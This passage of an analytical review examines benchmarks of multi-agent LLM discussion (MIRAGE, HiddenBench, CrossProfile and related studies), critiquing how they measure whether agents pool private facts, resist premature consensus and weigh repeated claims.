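Even if an LLM judge always agreed with people, its scores would not show whether good conversation helps agents solve the case. On Ghost Island, for example, several LLM judges preferred the same speaking rule, but the agents never voted.

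A poor judge can also hide a real relationship. Random errors in its scores pull a correlation towards zero, although averaging over many games cancels some of them out. Averaging doesn't remove a consistent bias, such as a preference for long answers.

Role-playing and accuracy might not rise together for another reason. Under the judge's instructions for training, an innocent player earns full marks for a truthful and helpful answer, and a murderer earns them for a convincing lie. If the same model plays both sides and improves at both, the innocent players share more but the murderer also hides more. The role-playing score then rises, while the share of correct votes may stay the same.

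A better test would run the same model on the same script many times. Researchers could have people rate only the innocent players' remarks, without knowing how the vote went, and then check whether games with higher ratings more often ended in a correct vote. That would remove most of the differences between models that complicate the eleven-model comparison.

### MIRAGE: interaction, clues and votes

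*MIRAGE* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared five models on eight scripts with two to ten characters each. The game alternates five times between open conversation, in which each player speaks once, and a phase in which a player either questions someone or reveals a clue to the whole group by investigating.

The interaction score is an LLM judge's rating of reasoning, communication, observation and creative thinking. The clue score is the percentage of available clues that the players investigated. The victory score is a mean reciprocal rank, which gives 1 if the murderer comes first in the vote, 1/2 for second place, 1/3 for third and so on. It isn't the percentage of games won, since a group that always put the murderer second would lose every game but score 50 out of 100.

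| Model | Interaction | Clues investigated | Victory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 70.06 | 27.46 | 29.11 |
| GLM-4-9B | 71.60 | 20.07 | 31.89 |
| GPT-4 | 76.54 | 19.01 | 34.69 |
| GPT-4o | 76.80 | 35.92 | 47.01 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 74.92 | 18.66 | 51.81 |

The correlation with victory is 0.66 for interaction and 0.14 for clues, again with only five models. Qwen-2-7B had the highest victory score, although it investigated the fewest clues and ranked third for interaction. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had almost the same interaction score, but GPT-4o did much better in the vote.

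The clue score is a weak guide partly because it counts every clue equally. Three new facts about a pair of boots would raise it more than the time of death. GPT-3.5 investigated more clues than any model except GPT-4o but had the worst victory score. When Cai and colleagues followed Qwen-2-7B over 100 rounds, it found ordinary clues quickly at first but found clues about the culprit's actions or identity more unevenly.

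By a rough calculation, ranking each script's characters in random order would earn an average victory score of about 43, and only GPT-4o and Qwen-2-7B did better. This estimate assumes that each script has one culprit and that every character is ranked. If a murderer whom nobody accuses scores zero, random ranking would earn less.

The interaction scores also depend heavily on the judge. Cai and colleagues had three models rate the same players:

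| Judge | Score for GPT-3.5 | Score for GPT-4 | Score for GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 67.97 | 60.73 | 62.78 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 70.06 | 76.54 | 76.80 |
| GPT-4o | 51.61 | 66.90 | 61.92 |

As judges, GPT-4 gives its highest score to GPT-3.5, which did worst in the vote, while GPT-4-turbo ranks the three players in the same order as the vote. Cai and colleagues treated GPT-4's preference as a bias and used GPT-4-turbo for their main results. Their choice is understandable, but it means the positive correlation between interaction and victory partly depends on which judge they picked.

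Cai and colleagues also tested whether players would react to a confession. In some games Qwen-2-7B played the culprit and had to admit to the crime, while one of four other models played the civilians. A trust index, which compares the other players' trust in a character with their suspicion, moved by less than four points out of 100 for every model. They write that only Yi-1.5-9B became more suspicious, but its index rose by 1.84 points, which by their own formula means more trust. Either way, the confession made little difference, and the players seem to have failed to take it into account, since they had certainly received the information.

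Asking a wider range of questions may not help either. Students tested single ChatGPT-4o agents and teams of two on situation puzzles, in which a solver asks questions to work out the story behind a strange scene. The teams asked more varied questions of about the same quality, but single agents discovered significantly more of the story, with or without a time limit. Coordinating may have hurt the teams more than the extra variety helped them. However, situation puzzles don't normally divide the clues between solvers, so neither agent had private knowledge to share.

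## HiddenBench: private facts that never enter the discussion

A murder mystery player may keep quiet to protect a secret. Li and colleagues removed that motive in HiddenBench, a set of 65 cooperative tasks in which all agents share the goal of finding the right answer. Groups with the facts divided among their agents were right 30.1% of the time on average across 15 models, while single agents with every fact were right 80.7% of the time.

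Li and colleagues conclude that the groups fail because agents don't state their private facts or ask what the others know. Their most direct test supports this, but they chose most of the tasks in a way that made deduction easy.

### Where to evacuate a village

In one task, four community leaders must decide where to take their villagers before the rain starts again. They all know that West City, across a bridge, has hotels with supplies, and that East Town, through a tunnel, offers shelter and volunteers. North Hill has only a school with little privacy, and a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to it but not the driveway. Each leader also has one private fact.

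| Leader | Private fact | What it suggests on its own |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The river is just below the bridge | People can still cross to West City |
| 2 | A dam upstream will release water in a minute | Not much, without knowing the river's level |
| 3 | The supply truck was heading for the tunnel | Supplies may be coming through East Town's tunnel |
| 4 | A massive fire is blocking the supply truck | The supplies will be late |

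Each fact matters only when combined with another. The facts about the river and the dam together show that the bridge will flood, and those about the truck and the fire show that the tunnel is blocked, so North Hill is the only option left.

This helps explain why a cooperative agent might leave out a decisive fact. Leader 4 has no reason to connect the fire with the tunnel unless leader 3 mentions where the truck was going, and leader 3 may see the truck as good news about East Town. One of them could solve the problem by asking what the others know about the tunnel, but nobody has told them that their facts differ.

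Li and colleagues gave this task and two others to groups of GPT-4.1 agents and to 24 groups of four people, who had 15 minutes to chat.

| | Before discussion | After discussion | With every fact from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

GPT-4.1 scored higher than people when given all the facts but lower after a discussion. Discussion closed about half of the gap between the initial score and the score with all the facts for people, and about a third of it for GPT-4.1. However, their 15-point difference after discussion could easily be due to chance because there were so few groups.

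### How the other tasks were made

Besides the three handmade tasks, HiddenBench has five adapted from experiments on people and 57 that GPT-4.1 wrote. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 another version of the evacuation task as an example to imitate. In that version, the driveway is also blocked and West City is the right answer.

GPT-4.1 wrote 200 candidate tasks. Li and colleagues had GPT-4.1 agents vote on each task without discussion, ten times with every agent given all the facts and ten times with the facts divided among them. They kept a task only if accuracy was at least 80% with all the facts and at most 20% with the facts divided.

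All 15 models came from the GPT, Gemini, Qwen and Llama families, and all are now at least a generation old. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, scoring 67.1% after discussion and 98.1% when it had every fact. GPT-5-Nano gained nothing from discussion. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning scored 75 points lower in a group than alone with all the facts, so skill at solving the puzzles did not ensure that a model could pool clues well.

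### Longer talks, larger groups and different prompts

Li and colleagues used GPT-4.1 and the three handmade tasks to test whether simple changes would help. They first varied the length of the discussion. Accuracy was 10.8% after five rounds, 20.0% after ten, 23.3% after 15 and 13.3% after 20, all far below 73.3%. They suggest that long discussions reinforce a wrong consensus. But they give margins of ±6.9 points for 15 rounds and ±3.3 for 20, and if these are standard errors, the drop from 15 to 20 rounds could be due to chance.

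Accuracy generally fell as groups grew, from 51.4% with three agents to 32.1% with four, 18.0% with five, 28.3% with six and 2.3% with seven. Some decline is expected when every private fact is necessary. If agents state each fact with a probability of 0.8, all the facts come out in 51% of three-agent discussions but only 21% of seven-agent ones. The actual drop was steeper, but group size may not be the only reason, because the puzzles also differed between groups. The groups of five, six and seven each had only five tasks, all newly written, and Li and colleagues report no margins of error for these scores.

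They also changed the prompts:

| Prompt | Average accuracy | Groups with a correct majority |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| Very cooperative | 24.2% | 23.3% |
| Reason step by step | 22.2% | 22.2% |
| Conflictual | 1.7% | 0% |
| Very conflictual | 25.8% | 0% |
| Others may have different facts | 36.7% | 36.7% |
| Share all your information | 46.7% | 46.7% |

Prompting for politeness or step-by-step reasoning made little difference. The two prompts that helped most were about the facts, although these scores are also reported without margins of error. If they are about as uncertain as the discussion-length results, the rise from 23.3% to 46.7% is probably real, but the rise to 36.7% may not be.

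The very conflictual agents show why average accuracy can mislead. About a quarter of their votes were correct, but no group had a correct majority. Agents that refuse to agree spread their votes over the three options, so some are right by chance.

The same problem affects the test of dissent, in which Li and colleagues told some or all of the four agents to be adversarial. With one adversarial agent, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 23.3% to 49.2%, which is too high for scattered votes alone to explain. Its accuracy was 34.2% with two adversarial agents, 24.2% with three and 37.5% with four. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 88.9% with no adversarial agents to 30.6% with one. GPT-5-Mini scored zero with no adversarial agents, and its best score with any was 36.1%.

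These scores are also uncertain. For every model except GPT-4.1, all the scores are multiples of 1/36, which would fit nine conversations of four agents each. With so few conversations, the drop for Gemini 2.5 Flash is probably real, but most of the smaller differences could be due to chance. The results don't establish a best number of dissenters, even for one model.

### Telling agents to share, and sharing for them

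An agent told to share everything still has to decide what to write. It may leave out a fact that seems irrelevant, or turn "the river is just below the bridge" into "the bridge is open", which omits the important detail about the river. The standard prompt also limits each message to one or two sentences, but a leader in the evacuation task has eight facts.

To remove the agents' choice over whether to share their facts, Li and colleagues tested a condition called Reveal-All, in which the program added all of an agent's facts to its first message. Unlike in the full-information condition, each agent still started with only its own facts and got the rest from the conversation. In a separate test, another agent acted as a secretary. After each round, it summarised what the group had disclosed, without adding facts of its own.

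These tests used 18 tasks: the three handmade ones and 15 picked at random. A later test of a discussion procedure with an exchange stage and then a decision stage used the same 18.

| Procedure | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% | 4.3% |
| With a secretary | 24.1% | 71.3% | Not tested |
| Exchange, then decide | 80.0% | 72.7% | 74.3% |
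| Reveal-All | 92.6% | 98.2% | Not tested |

Forced disclosure almost eliminated the failures. It also allows a rough estimate of how often agents disclosed everything by themselves. Let *d* be the share of ordinary discussions in which every private fact came out. If GPT-4.1 groups succeed 92.6% of the time whenever that happens, then

0.926 × *d* ≤ 0.037, so *d* ≤ 0.04.

On that assumption, at most about 4% of GPT-4.1's ordinary discussions on these tasks reached full disclosure, and at most about 18% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's did.

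However, the assumption may be too generous, because Reveal-All presents the facts as complete lists before anyone has argued for an answer. In an ordinary discussion, the facts would come out one at a time, perhaps after three agents had already agreed on East Town. If groups that disclosed everything this way were right only half the time, all the facts could have come out in up to 7% of GPT-4.1's discussions.

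The secretary's results are harder to explain if agents were only failing to share their private facts. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy rose from 17.3% to 71.3% with a secretary that could only repeat what agents had already said. The secretary's summaries may have exposed gaps and prompted agents to fill them. Or agents may have been stating the facts all along while the others overlooked them. Counting the private facts stated in the transcripts would settle this, but Li and colleagues report only accuracy.

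### Exchange, then decide

The two-stage procedure is a milder remedy than Reveal-All because agents still choose what to share, and nobody tells them that their facts differ. It works as follows:

1. In each of two exchange rounds, every agent states one or two facts that bear on the decision and gives one reason why the leading option may be wrong.
2. In a single decision round, every agent summarises the strongest evidence and what is still uncertain.
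3. The agents vote.

In the evacuation, leader 1 might first praise West City's hotels and then, when asked for a drawback, mention that the river is just below the bridge. That would give leader 2 a reason to bring up the dam.

Picking facts at random would not produce these results. Each leader has eight facts and can state at most four in two rounds, so a given private fact would be stated half the time, and all four private facts would be stated in 1 discussion in 16. With only four shared facts, as in the West City version, this would happen in 41% of discussions. GPT-4.1 was right 80% of the time, so its agents probably favoured private facts.

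There are two likely reasons. Once the others have stated the shared facts, an agent that wants to add something new has little left to share but its private fact. The request for an objection also brings out evidence against the favourite, which people in hidden-profile experiments tend to leave unsaid. Li and colleagues did not test the two requests separately, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

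Gemini 2.5 Flash did far worse with one adversarial agent on the three handmade tasks, but much better when every agent had to give one objection and then weigh the evidence.

### Why the starting scores differ

In ordinary discussion, GPT-4.1's accuracy was 23.3% on the three handmade tasks but 3.7% on the set of 18 tasks that includes them. Across all 65 tasks, it was about 34%, an average of the published scores for groups of three and four, weighted by the number of tasks for each group size. The Gemini models show the same pattern.

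| Model | Three handmade tasks | 18 tasks | All 65 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 23.3% | 3.7% | About 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88.9% | 17.3% | 55.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 66.7% | 4.3% | 39.4% |

Li and colleagues don't explain this. The 15 extra tasks may have been unusually hard, but that can't be the whole reason. Even if Flash-Lite had scored 66.7% on the handmade tasks again and got every other vote wrong, it would have averaged 11.1% on all 18 tasks. GPT-4.1 would have had to get almost every vote wrong on 15 randomly chosen tasks, though it was right about a third of the time on the rest of the benchmark. Even if it always failed on two-thirds of those tasks and always succeeded on the others, the chance of drawing 15 failures would be well under 1%.

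More likely, something about the procedure changed, such as the number of rounds. If so, the 3.7% is a poor guide to how GPT-4.1 usually does. Forced disclosure would still be a large improvement on 34%, but the upper limit on the share of GPT-4.1's discussions that brought out every fact would rise to about 37% across the whole benchmark (0.34 / 0.926).

### Is deduction really the easy part?

Reveal-All shows that agents can usually solve these tasks once the facts are shared. But GPT-4.1 had already solved 57 of the 65 tasks with full information, because Li and colleagues discarded candidate tasks on which it scored below 80%. This filter makes sense for isolating problems with discussion, but it means the benchmark can't show how often groups fail at deduction in general. On the three handmade tasks, which did not go through the filter, GPT-4.1 got more than a quarter of its votes wrong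 even when it had every fact.

Passing the filter with GPT-4.1 doesn't make a task easy for every model either. Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, ran the HiddenBench tasks on 12 models, including some from 2026. These are five of them:

| Model | Ordinary discussion | Every fact from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 9.7% | 36.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 26.7% | 77.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 28.2% | 82.6% |
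| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38.4% | 90.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 43.1% | 95.4% |

The smallest of these models would fail most of the tasks even if its group shared every fact. From Qwen3-14B upwards, most failures occur only when the facts are divided among the agents. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is much newer than Gemini 2.5 Pro and nearly as good with full information, but its groups did considerably worse, so using a newer model does not by itself solve the problem.

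Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration*, separated the two difficulties more cleanly. In one of their tasks, three agents assign ten jobs among themselves under resource limits that each can only partly see. The score is the value of their plan as a percentage of the best possible value. Wang and colleagues tested a group with the facts divided among its members, a single agent with all the facts, and a group in which everyone had all the facts and still held a discussion.

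| Model | Group, divided facts | One agent, all facts | Group, all facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 80.3 | 91.7 | 95.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 53.5 | 79.8 | 87.8 |
| GLM-4.7 | 60.1 | 58.5 | 79.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 49.7 | 40.5 | 55.0 |

The GPT-5.1 group scored about 15 points lower when the facts were divided among its agents. When every agent had all the facts, the group's plans fell less than five points short of the best. The GPT-4.1-mini group lost about five points to divided facts and 45 to poor planning. A program that worked out the best plan raised the fully informed GPT-4.1-mini group's score to 96.3, so its main difficulty was calculating the plan.

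For GLM-4.7 and GPT-4.1-mini, a group with divided facts scored higher than a single agent with all the facts. Wang and colleagues found cases in which discussion let agents notice and correct their mistakes. The single agent's score in the full-information condition is not a strict upper limit for groups, because that agent has no one to check its reasoning.

On an easier task, in which two agents plan a menu, GPT-5.1 scored 95.6 in discussion and 96.7 alone with all the facts. The agents had numbers for ingredients and preferences, and the program made each agent estimate the complete list before it spoke. Having to fill in the amount of rice can show an agent that it lacks that number, whereas a leader in the evacuation task has no list to show that it is missing information about the dam. This may be why pooling facts was so much easier for the menu, although the two experiments also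 used different models.

When the answer doesn't depend on every fact, accuracy can also overstate how much the agents shared. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answers, Wrong States*, divided reliable medical facts among agents and compared them with a system that had the complete record. The agents recovered about 34% less of the information, but their answers were only 7% to 12% less accurate. HiddenBench is less vulnerable to this problem because GPT-4.1 had to write tasks in which every private fact was necessary.

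### Agreeing too soon

Li and colleagues also read the conversations. Better groups noticed when something was new ("Your point about the dam is new to me") and asked for missing facts. Weaker groups agreed almost at once, with remarks like "I agree—let's choose East Town", before the private facts had come out. Early agreement removes the main reason to keep looking, because there is no difference of opinion left to explain. Li and colleagues give these remarks only as examples and don't report how often each behaviour occurred.

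Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, built a mathematical model of this kind of agreement. An agent whose view differs from the majority's hides it with probability *c* and states the majority's answer instead. It then adopts that answer as its own with probability *a*. If it speaks up instead, it may reconsider, and *γ* measures how much more often reconsidering leads to the right answer than to a wrong one.

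Suppose nearly everyone is wrong and only a small minority is right. Each round multiplies that minority by roughly

1 − *ca* + (1 − *c*)*γ*.

The minority grows if this is more than 1, which requires *c* to be below

*c*\* = *γ* / (*γ* + *a*).

With *a* = 0.5 and *γ* = 0.6, *c*\* is about 0.55. If agents hide their disagreement 30% of the time, the minority grows by 27% a round. If they hide it 70% of the time, the minority shrinks by 17% a round, and the group settles on the wrong answer.

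Mansuri and colleagues then tested nine models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Agents told to value cohesion hid disagreement more often than agents told to answer honestly, and gained less from discussion. In another test with four of the models, the researchers replaced each agent's public answer with the majority's, which removed nearly all the benefit of discussion. This is better evidence than the correlation that hiding disagreement makes discussion less useful.

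On HiddenBench, these newer models gained a lot from discussion, but their agents had more help than Li and colleagues' agents did. They were told in the prompt that everyone had private information. In every round, each agent also had to choose one private fact to show the group or write "NONE". The program then displayed the fact in full, so an agent could not lose the important part by paraphrasing. The gains may therefore be due to the procedure as much as to the models.

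Models shared more selectively on a task that Mansuri and colleagues wrote, in which a panel compares two job candidates by counting points in their favour. Most panel members start out preferring the weaker candidate, although they have two private points for the stronger one and only one for the weaker. Models that reason before answering mostly shared points that supported their current choice. GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model, shared more of the decisive evidence and gained more from discussion. Mansuri and colleagues also ran six models with reasoning on and off (for Gemini, turned down instead of off), and discussion helped all six less when reasoning was on.

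The mathematical model tracks only which agents are right and leaves out the facts they hold. It therefore underestimates how often a group recovers from a wrong majority. In the experiments, groups recovered when private clues reached the shared record. A group can escape a false consensus because someone objects or because someone shares a new fact, and on HiddenBench a private fact often gives its holder a reason to object.

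### CollabSim and the cost of politeness

In *CollabSim*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave a hidden profile to groups of three agents, who voted on a candidate, discussed for five minutes and voted again. With ordinary role prompts, all of the GPT-5.5 agents' votes were right, as were two-thirds of Qwen3.6's. None of the votes by Claude 4.6 Sonnet or Llama-4 agents were right.

The scores differ greatly between models, but every score is a multiple of a third. A single discussion with three voters would produce such scores, so there may have been very few runs. The experiment shows that GPT-5.5 can solve a hidden profile and that Claude 4.6 Sonnet can fail one, but it doesn't give a reliable success rate for either.

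Chen and colleagues also counted the messages that named the right candidate and mentioned one of the private facts in that candidate's favour. These made up 58% of GPT-5.5's messages and 28% of Claude's, but only 9% of Qwen3.6's, even though Qwen3.6 did better than Claude in the vote. Claude's agents evidently said something useful about the right candidate and still voted for someone else. The count includes repeats, so it doesn't show whether they mentioned all the facts they needed.

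Some agents received extra instructions, based on theories of human collaboration, to keep track of what their teammates understood and maintain a shared view of the task. With messages limited to 15 words, GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.6 both fell from 100% with ordinary prompts to zero with these instructions. In the logs, Chen and colleagues found agents that treated the theories as advice to be polite and agreed early instead of drawing out each other's evidence.

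The agents' own reports gave little indication of a problem. In the ordinary discussions, Llama-4 agents rated their confidence in the group's shared understanding at 0.94 out of 1, and then all voted for the wrong candidate. GPT-5.5 agents rated their confidence at 0.93.

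## CrossProfile: how stated facts are lost or misjudged

In HiddenBench, the private facts are always the useful ones, so a program that condensed a discussion for a final decision maker could do well by keeping the facts that the fewest agents stated. Imel and colleagues built another benchmark, CrossProfile, in which private facts can also mislead. On CrossProfile, keeping the rarest facts worked no better on average than keeping facts at random. The researchers also found that a model can choose badly even when given every fact, partly because it gives extra weight to facts that many agents stated.

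### Twelve facts about a scanner

CrossProfile has 60 decision problems, called templates. In one, a hospital panel must buy scanners from Brightline, Hallum or Ostrava, giving equal weight to price, electrical safety and speed of repair. Ostrava is the right answer and Hallum is the tempting wrong one. The template has 12 facts.

| Group | Facts | Effect on Ostrava's lead over Hallum |
|---|---|---|
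| Supporting | Ostrava passed its latest leakage tests, repairs scanners within four hours and was about 8% cheaper. Hallum took nine days over urgent repairs and later raised its bills by 11%. | +5 |
| Misleading | Hallum passed every safety inspection and usually sent engineers within two hours. Ostrava once failed a leakage test on a batch of scanners. | −3 |
| Irrelevant | Hallum runs an apprenticeship scheme, a burst pipe flooded Ostrava's headquarters, Brightline prints its manuals in large type, and a magazine disliked Ostrava's logo. | 0 |

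An option gets one point for each relevant fact in its favour and loses one for each fact against it. With all the facts, Ostrava scores 3 − 1 = 2, Hallum scores 2 − 2 = 0, and Brightline scores 0, so Ostrava leads by two points.

Each template has three groups of facts. A group is either shared, so that all four agents have it, or private, so that each fact goes to one agent. This gives 2³ = 8 versions of each template, so the 60 templates produce 480 tasks. The wording of the facts never changes, so any difference in accuracy between versions must come from who held which facts.

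When the supporting facts are private and the misleading ones are shared, the task is an ordinary hidden profile. An agent with all three misleading facts and one or two of the supporting ones finds Hallum the stronger choice. If instead the supporting facts are shared and the misleading ones are private, every agent starts with good reasons to choose Ostrava.

In the main experiment, the agents' discussion includes every fact. A program then condenses the discussion into a memory, usually limited to about 60% of the original length, and a model reads the memory and picks an option. Imel and colleagues mostly used Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, two small models from 2024. They repeated much of the work on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a fast and much newer model, with its reasoning turned off.

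### Which facts to keep

The program can fill the memory in several ways. It can start with the facts that the fewest agents stated, or with those that came up first. It can also have a model pick out the facts that concern the stated criteria, and keep those before any others. Or a model can write a summary. These are Qwen's results, where the last two columns are for versions with private irrelevant facts:

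| Memory | All eight versions | Supporting private, misleading shared | Supporting shared, misleading private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarest first | 64.0% | 96.7% | 22.2% |
| Relevant first | 72.6% | 74.4% | 67.2% |
| First mentioned | 61.0% | 26.1% | 96.1% |
| Summary | 72.0% | 56.1% | 91.1% |
| Random choice | 64.5% | 53.9% | 76.1% |
| Every fact | 73.1% | 54.4% | 91.1% |
| No facts | 42.2% | 42.2% | 42.2% |

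Keeping the rarest facts gave almost perfect results in the hidden profile and very poor ones when the ownership was reversed. Llama's accuracy also fell, from 97.2% to 18.3%. In the hidden profile, the memory held nearly all of the five supporting facts, the four irrelevant ones and none of the misleading ones. In the reverse case, the three misleading facts and four irrelevant ones went in first and left little room for the facts that favour Ostrava.

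Keeping the first-mentioned facts had nearly the opposite effect because all the shared facts came up in the first turn, which exaggerates the contrast between the two methods. But even compared with keeping random facts, the advantage of keeping rare facts changed by 41 percentage points for Qwen and 34 for Llama, depending on whether the misleading facts were shared or private.

This weakness doesn't show up on HiddenBench. When Imel and colleagues also had every fact stated in HiddenBench's discussions, Qwen reached 88.2% accuracy with a memory that kept the rarest facts, compared with 51.3% with a summary. A memory containing only the private facts did better, at 91.3%, while one containing only the shared facts scored 5.6%. Someone who developed a memory system using only HiddenBench could easily conclude that rare facts are the ones to keep.

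The same rule would work in the gardener case, where the group needs all four private clues and can forget about the boots. The rule would be riskier if a player were the murderer, because a lie usually has only one source. If the nephew falsely claimed to have heard the gardener in the study at 22:00, a program that kept the rarest claims would keep his. Imel and colleagues did not test agents that lie.

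### Relevant facts can still mislead

Starting with relevant facts gave the best average score of the selective methods for both small models. With Llama it scored 74.6%, compared with 58.7% for a summary. But in the hidden profile it was less accurate than keeping the rarest facts, by 22 points for Qwen and 20 for Llama.

The misleading facts pass the filters because they are relevant. Hallum's clean inspection record, for example, is about electrical safety, which the panel has to consider. The filters also made mistakes (Qwen's found only 66% of the relevant facts), so Imel and colleagues tried a perfect filter that used the correct labels. In the hidden profile, this still did worse than keeping the rarest facts, by 23 points for Qwen, 31 for Llama and 29 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. To exclude Hallum's good record, a filter would need to have the right answer, Ostrava, in advance, which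 would make the memory unnecessary.

Accuracy depended on the balance of the facts that remained in memory. In Qwen's hidden profiles, the rarest-first memory held on average 5.0 supporting facts and almost no misleading ones, a lead of about 5. The relevant-first memory held 4.4 supporting facts and 1.9 misleading ones, a lead of about 2.5. Across the methods that copied facts into memory, Qwen was right 13.5% of the time when the correct option was two points behind, 76.0% when it was two points ahead and 96.2% when it was at least four ahead. Llama's figures were almost the same. After Imel and colleagues controlled for the lead and for the tone of the irrelevant facts, the selection method made no detectable difference.

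Even small models could therefore weigh the facts they received fairly well when this only required counting. A murder mystery is harder because counting clues isn't enough. Three facts against the gardener cannot outweigh his alibi. Ines's clue that the victim was alive at 21:40 doesn't count for or against anyone by itself, so a filter for facts about suspects might discard it.

Qwen's filter found 77% of the relevant facts in favour of an option but only 48% of those against it, and Llama's found 95% and 71%. If each option is a possible culprit, an alibi is a fact against an option, so the filters might also miss alibis.

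### Four names beside one fact

A memory that contains every fact should be equally useful in all eight versions, because Ostrava always leads by two points. But Qwen was right 91.1% of the time when the supporting facts were shared and the misleading ones private, and only 54.4% when it was the other way round.

Part of the reason is that each line of the memory began with labels for the agents who had stated the fact. In the hidden profile, Hallum's good inspection record had four labels, while Ostrava's low price had one. When Imel and colleagues removed the labels, accuracy rose from 54% to 69% for Qwen, from 56% to 69% for Llama and from 73% to 97% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Shuffling the labels among the facts also raised accuracy by about 13 points for Qwen and Llama. The models evidently used the labels to judge which facts to trust.

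The labels can also help. When the supporting facts were shared and the misleading ones were private, removing the labels lowered Qwen's accuracy by 10.6 points, because the useful facts were the ones that had carried four labels.

Labels don't explain the whole difference. Across all versions, Qwen was 21.0 points more accurate when the supporting facts were shared than when they were private, and it was still 7.2 points more accurate without labels. The order of the facts may account for some of the remaining difference, since shared facts came up first and the memory kept that order. The larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro also did better with shared supporting facts, by 7.2 points on half of the templates, compared with 17.8 points for Qwen on the same templates. Imel and colleagues planned their main comparisons of memories in advance, but the tests with labels were exploratory.

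Gigone and Hastie (1993) tested a similar idea in *The Common Knowledge Effect*, with groups of three people who judged students from short descriptions. They hypothesized that a fact influences a group more if more members know it before the discussion. Imel and colleagues regard the label effect as a counterpart that appears after the discussion, when somebody reads the notes.

Giving more weight to a fact with four names beside it is reasonable if four people found it out separately. In CrossProfile they did not, because the program gave each shared fact to everyone. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, cite a formula for how many independent reports *k* related ones are worth, if their errors follow a bell curve, are equally large on average and have a correlation of *ρ*:

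*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

If four guests each saw the gardener for themselves and their mistakes are unrelated (*ρ* = 0), their reports count as four independent reports. If four detectives read the same guest's statement (*ρ* = 1), their reports count as one. With a correlation of 0.5, four reports count as 1.6 independent reports.

### What the agents actually said

In all these tests, the agents' discussion contained every fact. Imel and colleagues also let the same models discuss the 65 HiddenBench tasks freely for two rounds and counted how many private facts the agents stated. Li and colleagues had not reported this count.

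| | Qwen | Llama | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private facts stated in full | 0.0% | 2.4% | 1.7% |
| Groups with a correct majority vote | 23.6% | 31.8% | 24.6% |
| Correct decisions from the full transcript | 22.1% | 33.8% | 25.6% |
| Correct decisions with no notes | 33.8% | 36.9% | 35.9% |
| Correct decisions with every fact | 70.3% | 61.5% | 89.7% |

The disclosure figures are probably too low. A program searched the messages for the text of each fact, so an agent that said the river had almost reached the bridge would get no credit for "the river is just below the bridge". The agents could write only one or two sentences at a time, and some facts are several sentences long, which encourages paraphrase.

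Still, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved nearly 90% of the tasks when given every fact, but only about a quarter when given the transcripts. If the agents had paraphrased most of the decisive facts well, the transcripts should have been more useful, unless repeated support for the wrong option outweighed those facts. Models did worse with the transcript than when they had no notes and could only guess from the task description, by about 12 points for Qwen and 10 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. For Llama, the difference was only three points, which could be chance.

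*The Deliberative Illusion* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used an LLM judge to look for facts, so paraphrases could count. Its agents discussed moral dilemmas and questions in the news, and their opening statements together contained almost every important fact. By the third round, GPT-4.1 agents mentioned only 27% to 47% of these facts, and Gemini 3 agents mentioned 62% to 78%. These figures cover only what agents wrote in that round, so they show facts dropping out of the conversation after being stated. The agents in HiddenBench seem to fail earlier, although the tasks and prompts differ too much to compare the percentages directly.

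Imel and colleagues then changed the first-round prompt to try to bring more facts into the discussion. They again measured how often a model that read the full transcript made the right decision.

| Added instruction | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3% | 30.8% |
| State your evidence before recommending an option | 35.9% | 55.9% |
| State your evidence and recommend nothing yet | 28.2% | 59.0% |
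| Recommend nothing yet | 22.6% | 40.5% |
| Write a full, careful reply | 31.3% | 38.5% |

Asking for evidence first brought Llama close to the 61.5% it had scored when given every fact. Banning early recommendations as well added little. None of the instructions clearly helped Qwen, though it solved 70.3% of the tasks when given every fact. Imel and colleagues don't explain why the two models differed. Qwen's agents may have stated no more of their private facts than before, which could be checked by counting the facts in the new transcripts.

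The choice of memory started to matter once Llama's agents gave their evidence. In the original discussions, the rarest-first, first-mentioned and summary memories all scored between 29% and 33%. When the agents were asked for evidence and told not to make recommendations, the rarest-first memory scored 57.1%, the summary 53.2% and the first-mentioned memory 22.9%.

Mansuri and colleagues separately measure how often a group shares enough evidence to determine the answer and how often it answers correctly once it has. In their tasks, groups almost never succeeded without enough evidence, so accuracy is roughly the product of these two rates. A group that shares enough evidence half the time and uses it correctly 80% of the time would be right about 40% of the time. GPT-4o-mini shared more of the decisive evidence than the reasoning models but made worse use of it.

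### When everyone suspects the gardener

If all four detectives say that the gardener looks guilty based on the same shared clues, a model that reads the discussion may treat their agreement as four pieces of evidence.

Removing speakers' names from the transcript might not help. Each fact appears only once in CrossProfile's memories, regardless of the number of labels, while a transcript can contain the same accusation many times. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, Hu and Qu (2026) gave six small models a question, then showed them six lines that asserted a wrong answer. With no speaker named, the models abandoned 66.5% of the answers they had first got right, compared with 10.3% when asked only to check their answer. Attributing the lines to six numbered people reduced the figure to 57.4%. A group that keeps accusing the same suspect would probably do better to write down each clue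 once and leave out the accusations.

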